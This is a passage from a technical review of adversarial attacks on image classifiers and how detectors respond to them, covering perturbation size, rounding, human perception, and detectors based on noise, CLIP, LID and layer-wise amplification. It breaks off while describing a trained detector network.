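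For the L2 version, Carlini and Wagner report an average of 0.169 in their 2017 paper, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 91.5% accuracy. That number is comparable with Feinman's only if it uses the same pixel scale. On a 0–255 scale, 0.169 would be a fraction of one grey level spread over the whole image, and it would vanish as soon as anyone saved the file. A 0–1 scale also fits the 2016 paper, in which Carlini and Wagner state that scale and report similar sizes for another CIFAR-10 network: 0.33 for a randomly chosen target class and 0.17 for the easiest one. (The 0.17 is a little flattering, since that network misclassified about 20% of images to begin with, and those needed no change.)

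The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack produced perturbations about one-sixteenth the length of the FGSM perturbations in Feinman's study. The exact ratio is unreliable because the two papers used different networks. Carlini and Wagner's use of targeted attacks probably doesn't exaggerate the difference, though, since targeted attacks tend to need larger changes.

Some of the gap in size comes from fixing ε in advance. When Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, FGSM needed an average ε of 0.015 for the easiest target class on CIFAR-10. That gives an L2 size of about 0.83, which is still roughly five times the 0.17 that their own attack needed on the same network. The rest of the gap must come from the direction of FGSM's step.

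Xu and colleagues measured all three sizes for each attack, which makes their results more informative than an L2 average alone. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. For the targeted attacks, it gives the version that targets the next class in the list.

| Attack | Images fooled | L2 size | Largest change, in grey levels | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 0.863 | 4 | 99.7% |
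| BIM | 92% | 0.368 | 2 | 99.3% |
| DeepFool | 98% | 0.235 | 7 | 99.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100% | 0.288 | 9 | 76.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 100% | 0.446 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 100% | 2.103 | 166 | 1.9% |
| JSMA | 100% | 4.954 | 228 | 7.9% |

DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner produce the smallest perturbations in the table by L2 norm, but their largest single changes are about twice FGSM's. Unlike FGSM's, their perturbations are very uneven. The typical change under DeepFool is about 1 grey level, but a few values change by 7. The ratio is greater on ImageNet, where the typical change under Carlini–Wagner is about 0.4 grey levels and the largest is about 5.

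DeepFool's perturbations are slightly smaller than Carlini–Wagner's here, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's own comparison on CIFAR-10 they were five times as large (0.85 against 0.17). The settings differ because Xu and colleagues gave Carlini–Wagner a fixed target, while DeepFool could go to whichever class it found nearest. Their Carlini–Wagner images also had an average confidence of 98%, far too high for images on the decision boundary, so they must have set κ well above zero. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were still only a third as long as FGSM's, so a small perturbation can take an image well past the boundary.

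### What rounding does

Saving an attacked image rounds every value to a whole grey level, so changes of less than half a level disappear and slightly larger ones grow to a full level. For example, if an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, the saved value is 120, but if it raises the pixel to 120.6, the saved value is 121.

Rounding doesn't change an FGSM perturbation if ε is a whole number of grey levels. But the L2 size of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner report corresponds to a typical change of 0.8 grey levels, and because the changes are uneven, many individual ones must be smaller. Rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 of a level would have an L2 size of about 0.063 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is more than a third of 0.169 but only about 2% of FGSM's 2.74. With κ = 0, the image also sits almost exactly on the decision boundary, so losing even a little of the perturbation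 can return it to the correct class.

Carlini and Wagner say that their pixel-by-pixel repair of rounded images never failed, and all their reported success rates were measured after rounding. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, except JSMA, which has nothing to round because it sets each chosen pixel to 0 or 255. Rounding is little defence against an attacker who allows for it. On ImageNet, the L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack could obtain any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level.

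Some published measurements describe images that could not be saved exactly in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report that DeepFool changed 98.4% of pixels with an average L2 size of 0.726. If each of those pixels had changed by one whole level in just one colour, the L2 size would have been about 0.87, so many of the changes must have been fractions of a level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so a detector that receives the fractional values directly may give a different score once the image has been saved and reloaded.

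### What people can see

Carlini and Wagner could not distinguish any of their L2 or L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 from the originals by eye. Nearly all of their L2 attacks on MNIST were also invisible to them, but they could see the L0 attacks on MNIST. These are two researchers' impressions of their own images. Experiments with larger groups of people use different attacks and address different questions, so they don't provide a ranking of visibility from FGSM to Carlini–Wagner.

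Noise from sign-based attacks is easiest to see in flat areas, such as a clear sky or a plain wall. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested this with BIM and a modified version of it. The modified attack computes the entropy of the grey values around each pixel:

S = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the share of nearby pixels with a given grey value. A patch with a single grey value has zero entropy, and a patch of grass or fur has high entropy. The attack changes only pixels where the entropy exceeds a threshold.

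Göpfert and colleagues took 80 ImageNet photographs and used each attack to push the Inception v3 network to 99% confidence in a chosen wrong class. Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and had to say whether the two pictures were identical. Each pair showed the original with itself, its BIM version or its modified version. People called the BIM pairs identical less than half the time and the modified pairs more than half the time, and the difference was very large (a Cohen's d of about 2.3, where 0.8 counts as large). Participants still called the modified pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the modified images as different from the originals. But placement clearly matters a great deal, because both attacks had the same goal and confidence,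 and restricting an attack to fewer pixels generally forces it to change each of them more.

The BIM images in this study were far past the decision boundary, and the L∞ limit was too loose to have any practical effect. The result therefore provides little evidence about BIM-A, or about FGSM at a small ε.

Sen et al. started from a photograph and increased the perturbation in a chosen direction until an average person would notice a difference. For a photograph of a panda and FGSM's direction, this happened at 4 grey levels, so people would probably notice an attack with the usual limit of 8. Sen et al. also point out that the threshold varies with direction, and that there may be no single ε that separates visible from invisible changes.

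*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which studies a different kind of attack, reports results that fit that warning. The attack adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. With the noise limited to 8/255, volunteers picked out the altered picture 60.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and at 4/255 they did no better than guessing. The photographs and the task differ from those of Sen et al., so the direction of the noise is only one possible reason for the lower visibility.

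For a single attack, stronger noise is easier to see. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), participants compared original and attacked pictures and rated the difference as imperceptible, perceptible or annoying. Their ratings rose strongly with ε. The study left out values of ε below one grey level because a display rounds them away.

Unlike FGSM, attacks that change few pixels change each one strongly, and an isolated bright dot stands out. In *GreedyFool* (2020), 60 people scored how noticeable the changes were in CIFAR-10 images from three attacks. The one-pixel attack, which has the smallest possible L0 size, got the worst score in most classes. JSMA wasn't among the three, but it changes pixels by almost their full range, so its perturbations should be visible for the same reason.

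Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read digits altered by JSMA, which is a much easier condition to meet than invisibility. They showed MNIST digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk. When JSMA had altered less than 14.29% of the pixels, people recognised 95% of the images as digits and identified 90% correctly. Above that level, the share identified correctly fell to 71%.

These results give some support to the claim in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) that the usual measures of perturbation size do not correlate with human judgement. The study collected people's ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen alternative measures of image quality.

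People may respond slightly to a perturbation they can't see. Google DeepMind (2024) showed volunteers two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which was more cat-like. More than half the time, they chose the copy that had been altered to make a network call it a cat, and in some pairs no pixel value had changed by more than 2 grey levels. The effect seems negligible in ordinary recognition. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, found that neither PGD nor Carlini–Wagner noise affected how accurately people categorised images, although it found signs that the early visual cortex responded differently to them.

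### Noise estimators and a CLIP-based detector

A computer can detect perturbations that people can't see. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on seven attacks and four classifiers (Wide ResNet, ResNet34, DeiT-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny). The main dataset was Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack, which is a standard package of several strong attacks, and Square Attack, which tries random block-shaped changes and doesn't use gradients. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for every attack except DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which have no such limit and followed the settings of their original papers.

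Two of the detectors estimate how noisy an image is. One uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a set of values from their median. The other uses wavelets, which split an image into coarse shapes and fine detail. Noise adds fine detail everywhere, so an unusually high level of fine detail may mean the image has been perturbed.

The detector that Krakover and colleagues propose uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, and a picture's list should point in a similar direction to that of a caption that fits it. The detector works as follows:

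1. It measures the similarity between the image and ten fixed captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with unnatural texture".
2. It standardises the ten similarities, using their averages and spreads over 200 clean images.
3. It combines them into one score, weighting them along the direction in which the clean images vary most.

The detector needs neither adversarial examples nor access to the classifier under attack, but the researchers chose the captions by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set. The wording matters, since "A noisy image" was useless against all the attacks.

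The AUROCs for attacks on Wide ResNet, in percent, were:

| Attack | Median absolute deviation | Wavelet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| PGD | 79.1 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| AutoAttack | 82.4 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| BIM | 62.9 | 82.9 | 99.4 |
| Square Attack | 81.5 | 70.3 | 93.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.0 | 50.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepFool | 50.0 | 50.1 | 77.6 |

The wavelet estimator separates FGSM images from clean ones almost perfectly and does no better than a coin toss on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The pattern holds for all four classifiers. Its AUROC for FGSM ranges from 94.1% to 99.6%, and for Carlini–Wagner it never exceeds 50.9%. CLIP does better on Carlini–Wagner but varies more, from 62.8% on ConvNeXt-Tiny to 86.3% on ResNet34. (A Mahalanobis-distance detector, which works on the classifier's hidden activations, was also in the comparison.)

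These results are the clearest support so far for the common claim that small perturbations are harder to detect. The image-statistics detector of Aldahdooh and colleagues was trained on PGD images, but these three detectors were not, so training on similar attacks can't explain why they detect FGSM examples better.

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. They used the Sobel algorithm, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, to find the edges in 200 images and in the corresponding perturbations. For attacks on DeiT-Small, the edges of Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations matched the image edges more closely than those of the other perturbations did. They argue that CLIP is sensitive to added noise, and that a change that follows the outlines of objects doesn't look like noise.

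DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner make their largest changes to the pixels that most affect the network's output. If those pixels lie along outlines and in texture, the perturbation will be concentrated there. FGSM changes even a patch of empty sky by the full 8 grey levels, though the patch has almost no influence on the prediction.

### Failed attacks

An attack that fails may return the original image unchanged, leaving nothing to detect. Some attacks also leave an image unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong. FGSM, however, adds its noise whether or not the prediction changes. In Feinman's study, the classifier still got 7% of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10 right, and in Xu's, FGSM failed on 54% of the MNIST images. An image-noise detector can flag those failures as easily as the successes. Counting failed attacks can therefore make Carlini–Wagner look harder to detect than it is, without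 doing the same for FGSM.

The main text of the paper by Krakover and colleagues doesn't say whether they removed failed attacks. But their AUROCs put a limit on how much this could matter. Suppose a share f of the "attacked" images are unchanged and otherwise resemble the clean ones. The detector ranks those at chance, so if its AUROC on the images that did change is A, the overall figure is

AUROC = ½f + (1 − f)A

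A can't exceed 1, so f can't exceed 2(1 − AUROC). For Carlini–Wagner on Wide ResNet, the CLIP detector's AUROC is 78.0%, so at most 44% of the images were unchanged. Even if 44% were unchanged, the wavelet estimator's AUROC on the remaining images would be only 50.9%. Failed attacks therefore can't explain why the wavelet estimator misses Carlini–Wagner.

Unchanged images could in principle explain all of CLIP's difficulty, because if 44% of the images were unchanged, CLIP would have had to detect the rest perfectly. This seems unlikely. ResNet34 was the least accurate of the four classifiers, so it should have had the most images that were misclassified from the start and needed no change. Yet CLIP's AUROC for Carlini–Wagner was highest on that network. This doesn't rule out attacks that failed for other reasons, such as a badly chosen constant c.

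### Size or shape

Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations differ from FGSM's in both size and shape, and either difference might be enough to defeat a noise estimator.

If a noise estimator measures the fine detail in a clean photograph as noise of 3 grey levels, FGSM's 8 levels would raise the estimate to √(3² + 8²) = 8.5, because independent noise adds in squares. That increase is easy to spot. Krakover and colleagues' main text gives no measured sizes for Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool, but the typical change in Xu's ImageNet tests was 0.4 to 0.5 levels. Adding 0.5 would raise the estimate only from 3 to 3.04. Estimates for clean photographs differ from one another by far more than that, so the estimator would not detect the perturbation even if it were pure noise.

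Shape can have the same effect at equal size. Wavelet estimators usually take the median of the fine-detail values, so that a few strong edges don't count as noise. Consider nine such values, two of which come from an edge:

| Image | Fine-detail values | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 20, 30 | 3 |
| 4 added everywhere | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 24, 34 | 7 |
| 8.5 added at the edge only | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 28.5, 38.5 | 3 |

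Both changes have an L2 norm of about 12. The change spread over all nine values more than doubles the median, while the change confined to the edge leaves the median unchanged.

Square Attack provides some evidence that the shape of the perturbation matters. Like FGSM, it shifts nearly every value by the full ε, so the two have about the same L2 size, but its shifts form stripes and blocks, which add much less fine detail. On DeiT-Small, the wavelet estimator's AUROC was 96.0% for FGSM and 56.9% for Square Attack. Unchanged images can't explain this gap, because CLIP's AUROC for Square Attack on the same network was 97.8%, so at most about 4% of the images were unchanged.

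Perturbation size clearly matters for CLIP, because the distance between its outputs for clean and attacked images grew steadily as Krakover and colleagues raised the attack's size limit. Their edge comparison suggests that shape matters too, but it covers only seven attacks, and the two whose perturbations follow the edges are also the two that minimise L2 size, so it can't separate the effect of shape from that of size.

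Perturbations from attacks that don't minimize perturbation size can also resemble the image. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from many networks and many noisy copies of an image to cancel out the random-looking parts. People could then name the original image's class from the BIM perturbation alone about 81% of the time. VGG-16, a standard network, was correct 56% of the time for BIM and 38% for both Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, compared with about 5% for perturbations from a single network. BIM perturbations evidently also contain a good deal of image structure, but noise obscures it in a single perturbation.

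The wavelet estimator measures that layer of noise, which is largely separate from what fools the classifier. When Feinman and colleagues added random noise of the same size as their adversarial perturbations to CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 79.2%, whereas FGSM reduced it to 7%. A more direct way to separate the effects of size and shape would be to shrink FGSM's perturbations to the L2 size of Carlini–Wagner's and run the same detectors again. Many of the shrunken perturbations would no longer fool the classifier, but that wouldn't affect a detector that looks only at the image.

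## How a perturbation changes the hidden activations

A detector that works on the image can measure only the perturbation itself, while one attached to the classifier measures it after several layers have transformed it. Those layers can make the perturbation many times larger or smaller.

### The first-order account

Write zₗ(x) for the activations that layer l computes from image x. For a small perturbation r, the shift in those activations is approximately

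zₗ(x + r) − zₗ(x) ≈ Jₗ r

Jₗ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of derivatives like the one in JSMA, but for the layer's activations instead of the class outputs. Suppose an image has two pixels and a layer has two activations, with sensitivities of 5 and 4 for the first activation and 4 and 5 for the second. Raising both pixels by 0.1 shifts both activations by 0.9. Raising one pixel by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 shifts each activation by 0.1, in opposite directions. The two perturbations are the same size by L0, L2 and L∞, but the first shifts the activations nine times as far. Doubling either perturbation doubles its shift, so the shift depends on both the size and the direction of the perturbation.

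In general, a Jacobian has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own multiplier, called a singular value. In the example the singular values are 9 and 1. If αₖ is the part of the perturbation that lies along direction k, and σₖ is that direction's singular value, the length of the shift is

‖J r‖ = √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to study how perturbations travel through a network. A perturbation grows along directions with singular values above 1 and shrinks along those with singular values below 1.

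The Jacobian of a deep layer is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers up to it. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) derives this product by replacing each layer in turn with a linear approximation. Amplification therefore compounds, so ten layers that each double a perturbation would enlarge it 1,024 times, provided that the change in each layer's output points in a direction that the next layer also doubles. The approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, and it breaks down when the Jacobian maps the perturbation to zero, because any effect then comes from higher-order terms.

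### Why adversarial directions grow more than noise

Random noise is spread about evenly over all input directions, so a layer multiplies the noise's length by roughly the root-mean-square of the layer's singular values. Suppose a layer takes in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and has one singular value of 50, with the rest equal to 1. Random noise grows by a factor of about 1.35, because almost none of it lies in the direction with singular value 50. A perturbation entirely in that direction grows by a factor of 50.

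Attacks on the classifier are designed to change the class scores, not to find any hidden layer's most sensitive direction. But a perturbation affects the scores only through the hidden layers, so a direction that changes the scores effectively tends to be one that the later layers amplify.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the decision boundary is flat and the image has d values, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the predicted class. This is because only about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards the boundary. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the photographs in their ImageNet tests. This fits with what Feinman and colleagues found, that random noise of the same size as their adversarial perturbations barely lowered the classifier's accuracy.

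The advantage remains even if the attacker can use only a small part of the space. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that an attacker confined to m randomly chosen dimensions out of d needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum, or only about ten times the minimum if m is 1% of d. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each, and the perturbations needed with 1% of the dimensions were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted. The theory assumes that the boundary between any two classes curves only slightly, so the close match suggests that real boundaries are fairly flat near natural images.

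### Measurements layer by layer

Rothauge and colleagues compared FGSM perturbations with random noise of the same size in ResNet-110, a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its main part has three stages of 18 residual units (small groups of layers whose output is added to their input). For ten images, they measured the difference between the clean and perturbed activations after every unit. In the first two stages, both kinds of perturbation mostly grew, but the FGSM perturbations grew faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, while the FGSM perturbations grew sharply towards the end.

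That late jump occurs even though fewer singular values exceed 1 in the last units than in earlier ones. It happens because FGSM's perturbation, unlike the random noise, lined up much more closely with the direction of the largest singular value by the final unit than it had before. Ten images and one architecture are a small sample, but other networks show a similar difference between FGSM's perturbation and random noise.

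Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how far a perturbation shifts the activations at each layer of Inception v3, as a fraction of the size of the clean activations. They averaged the results over 30 ImageNet pictures attacked with four-step BIM, which was limited to changing each pixel value by 16 grey levels. The adversarial shift grew through the network and by the end was far larger than the shift from Gaussian noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

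*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports the same layer-by-layer growth for PGD in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Under Gaussian noise, sensitivity peaked at the third layer instead. Early layers respond to fine detail of any kind, which may be why noise affects them most.

### An illustration: detectability from size alone

The first-order account suggests a simple model of detection, which is only an illustration and not a fit to any data. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution for clean images and another, with the same spread, for attacked images. Call the distance between the two averages d′, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

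AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

Suppose d′ is proportional to the perturbation's L2 size, as it would be if the detector responded to the shift at some layer and every attack had the same direction. Suppose also that d′ = 3 at an L2 size of 1.74, which FGSM produces on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The table also gives the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, which is Φ(d′ − 1.645).

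| L2 size | d′ | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 3.00 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.87 | 1.50 | 86% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.17 | 0.29 | 58% | 9% |

The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack needs a perturbation of size about 0.17 on the same dataset. In this model, the detector that catches nine in ten FGSM images does little better than guessing on Carlini–Wagner images, purely because their perturbations are a tenth the size.

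### The bounds on local intrinsic dimensionality

Some theory also ties one detection score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), to perturbation size. LID uses the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. If data fill m dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by 2ᵐ. The dimension is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the number of neighbours grows, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the radius grows.

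For example, suppose a clean image has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 100 within distance 2. Its estimated dimension is ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3. If an attack moves the image 0.4 at right angles to all of these neighbours, the two radii become 1.08 and 2.04, by Pythagoras, and the estimate rises only to 3.6. If the attack moves it by 4, the radii become 4.12 and 4.47, and the estimate jumps to 28 because all the neighbours are now at nearly the same distance.

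Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to prove that larger perturbations lead to larger LID values. They consider a clean image, its attacked version and a clean reference image. Let p be the distance that the attack moved the image, q the distance from the attacked image to the reference, and F(r) the share of the data within distance r of the attacked image. When p is less than q and the dataset is large enough, their theorem gives

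ln(F(q)/F(p)) / ln(q/p + η) ≤ LID ≤ ln(F(q)/F(p)) / ln(q/p − η)

where η is a small positive number. As p grows towards q, the denominators shrink, which pushes both bounds up.

But the numerator also shrinks, because F(p) approaches F(q). If the data fill m dimensions evenly around the attacked image, the two effects cancel and both bounds stay close to m for a perturbation of any size. So the bounds alone don't prove that LID rises with perturbation size. LID does rise if the attack moves the image away from the data, as in the example with right angles.

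Another theorem in the paper gives a higher lower bound for attacks that move the image away from the reference, replacing q in the denominator with the original distance between the clean image and the reference. This bound can't hold in general. For data that fill ten dimensions evenly, with an original distance of 1, p = 0.5, q = 1.5 and η close to zero, the supposed lower bound is 10 × ln 3 / ln 2, or about 15.8, which is above the true value of 10.

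The experiments support the link better. Weerasinghe and colleagues took 50 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, moved them in the direction of a gradient-based attack, and found that the estimated LID and both bounds increased with perturbation size. Only 5.6% of the perturbations on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 brought the image closer to the reference, so the attack mostly moved images away from the data.

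But these tests used pixel values rather than hidden activations, and perturbations up to 2.5 times the distance to the reference image. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by a typical 0.18 per value are about 10 apart in L2. FGSM's perturbation of 1.74 is 0.17 times that distance, and Carlini–Wagner's perturbation of 0.17 is 0.017 times. The bounds become numerically unstable near zero. Weerasinghe and colleagues consider this unimportant because an attack needs a sizeable perturbation to affect the prediction, but minimum-perturbation attacks are an exception. The relative shift may be much larger in the hidden layers, where the perturbation is amplified.

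### Early layers and late layers

Under the size model, a small perturbation causes a small shift at whichever layer the detector uses. This assumption is reasonable for the first few layers, because the perturbation has passed through few operations that could amplify it. It can't be right at the end of the network, because every successful attack changes the predicted class.

If the correct class leads by 8 logits, a successful attack has to remove that whole lead, no matter how few pixels it changes or how little it changes them. In a network where a perturbation can reduce the lead by up to 50 per unit of L2 size, the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.16. In a less sensitive network, where the limit is 5 per unit, it has size 1.6. The perturbations differ tenfold in size but shift the logits by the same amount. A small minimum perturbation is therefore as much a sign of a sensitive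 network as of a subtle attack.

On a single network, FGSM's larger perturbation will often shift the late layers further than Carlini–Wagner's does, but the effect of perturbation size seems to weaken with depth. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* varied PGD's perturbation limit from 1 to 8 grey levels and found that the correlation between the limit and the neurons' sensitivity gradually declined from layer to layer.

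The most direct evidence that pixel size and late shift can come apart is from the denoisers that Liao and colleagues built. A denoiser is a network that tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. They trained one to restore the original pixels and another to restore the classifier's original logits, then tested both on attacks that ignored the denoiser. These are the results for attacks on the same Inception v3 network with a limit of 16 grey levels:

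| Defence | Classifier's accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 69.2% | 76.2% |

The pixel denoiser reduced the average difference from the original image to less than two-fifths of what the attack had caused. This didn't help the classifier at all, because the layers amplified the remaining perturbation until the top layer's activations shifted about as much as they did without denoising. The logit denoiser's images differed from the originals more than the attacked images did, but the shift in the top layer fell to about the level that random noise causes. A perturbation's effect on the late layers can therefore depend far more on its direction than on its size.

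A detector attached to an early layer can therefore miss a small perturbation that causes a large shift in a late layer's activations. But a large shift helps a detector only if the shifted activations look unusual.

### At the boundary and beyond it

A detector receives only the image it is testing, not a clean version, so it can't directly measure how far the activations have shifted. It can compare them with the activations of ordinary images, often images from the predicted class. In that comparison, activations that have shifted further can look more normal.

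In a simple illustration, the activations of two classes lie on a line, one centred at 0 and the other at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The decision boundary is at 5, and an attack starts from a typical image of the class at 0.

| Where the attack stops | Shift from the clean image | Distance from the centre of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, just past the boundary | 5.1 | 4.9 |
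| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 14 | 4 |

The smallest successful shift leaves the activations almost five standard deviations from the predicted class, in a region with hardly any clean images. An attack that moves them nearly twice as far puts them at the centre of the wrong class, where this detector does not flag them. Under the size model, the attack that stops at 5.1 should be the hardest of the four to detect, but here it is the easiest.

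Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0 and DeepFool resemble the attack that stops at 5.1, while BIM-B and PGD may land deep inside the wrong class. FGSM may also land there, but it changes pixels that barely affect the prediction, and those changes can push the activations off the line between the two classes. For example, an FGSM image might reach 10 on the line and still be 4 away from the centre in another direction. Its activations then look unusual even though the prediction is confident. How often this happens depends on the network and on ε.

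Stopping at the boundary also leaves the network's output sensitive to small changes in the image. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured curvature using the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and found that they were on average about ten times as large at adversarial images as at the originals. The paper attributes this sensitivity to the optimisation that generates the examples.

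The loss can curve more near the decision boundary even when the boundary is flat, which is compatible with the flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues inferred. A two-class linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the curvature of its cross-entropy loss is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the predicted class. This product is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 at 99% confidence, so the curvature is about 25 times higher at the boundary. An attack that continues to 99% confidence in the wrong class therefore returns to the low curvature of a confident clean image.

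### A few large shifts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that most of the amplification happens at a small number of layers instead of building up evenly. For each layer k, they take the squared shift between the clean and perturbed activations and divide it by the number of activations, which gives dₖ. The amplification from one layer to the next is then

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001)

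where the constant keeps the denominator away from zero. To set a reference for harmless changes, they applied random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and took the average amplification plus three standard deviations.

The experiments used four networks (two ResNets and two VGGs) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At least one amplification exceeded its reference in 3.6% of the harmlessly altered images and in 87.5% of the attacked ones. On average, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total.

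On CIFAR-10, the amplification usually occurred at the final step into the logits. In the ResNets on the other two datasets, it occurred between the third and fourth groups of layers, and in the VGG networks on ImageNet, it occurred at the first step. So amplification isn't always a late-layer effect, and a detector fixed to one layer may miss it in another network.

The share of images that exceeded the reference also depended on the attack. It was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for FGSM, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for Carlini–Wagner. This order may not support the common claim that small perturbations are harder to detect, because this version of Carlini–Wagner had an L∞ limit of 8/255 and only 50 steps, and may have produced much larger perturbations than the usual L2 version.

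Since these measurements need the clean image, Yun and colleagues designed two scores that do without it. Neither uses adversarial images for training.

Recovery Testing trains small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The reconstruction errors should rise if an attack disturbs the usual relation between layers. The score multiplies the logarithm of the average error by a measure of how unevenly the errors are spread across the layers. With four layers, this measure is zero when the errors are equal and has a maximum of 1.39. It is 1.22 if the formula gives one layer a weight of 97% and the others 1% each.

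Logit-layer Testing applies up to six slight transformations to the image. Yun and colleagues train the transformations on clean images so that the prediction stays stable while the hidden activations still change. The score is high when the prediction changes a lot compared with the hidden activations. It also gives more weight to images with an uncertain prediction, because uncertainty suggests the decision boundary is near.

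Yun and colleagues varied the L∞ limit on the perturbation from 0.01 to 0.1 for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack on CIFAR-10. As the limit increased, the AUROC of Recovery Testing generally rose, while that of Logit-layer Testing often fell. The results varied between attacks, and the detectors had less training than in the main experiments. A score combining the two tests changed more smoothly than either one.

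The rise fits the size model, since a larger perturbation disturbs the relation between layers more. A plausible explanation for the fall is that a larger limit lets the attack push the image farther past the boundary into the wrong class, where the prediction is more certain and slight transformations affect it less. Yun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and another of their experiments suggests that certainty is only part of it. When they removed the weight for uncertain predictions, the AUROC of Logit-layer Testing fell from 98.6% to 59.4% for PGD but stayed at 97.5% for FGSM.

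Even the smallest limit in this experiment, 0.01 per value, allows a change to a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 size of 0.55, more than three times the Carlini–Wagner figure of 0.17. The curves therefore don't show what happens at the sizes where the two attacks differ most.

A separate test with an L2 version of PGD shows that a fairly small perturbation can still go well past the boundary. An L2 limit of 0.3 had already reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.7%, and Yun and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.6 to bring the accuracy to zero. Spread over a whole CIFAR-10 image, an L2 size of 0.6 is a typical change of less than 3 grey levels. At that limit, Recovery Testing had an AUROC of 95.1%, Logit-layer Testing 97.2% and the combined score 98.1%. The illustrative size model would have predicted an AUROC of about 77% for a perturbation of that length, although its starting value of d′ = 3 was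 arbitrary.

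## Trained detectors and distance from the training data

A detector that works on hidden activations needs a rule for which activations count as suspicious. Its designers can train it to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones, or they can measure how widely the activations of ordinary training images spread and flag any image whose activations fall far outside that range.

### A detector network on a middle layer

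Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to one layer of a classifier. This detector takes the layer's activations as its input and returns a probability that the image is adversarial. They built it in three steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run one attack on every training image, to get equal numbers of clean and attacked images.
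3. Train the detector to tell the two apart, with cross-entropy as the loss.

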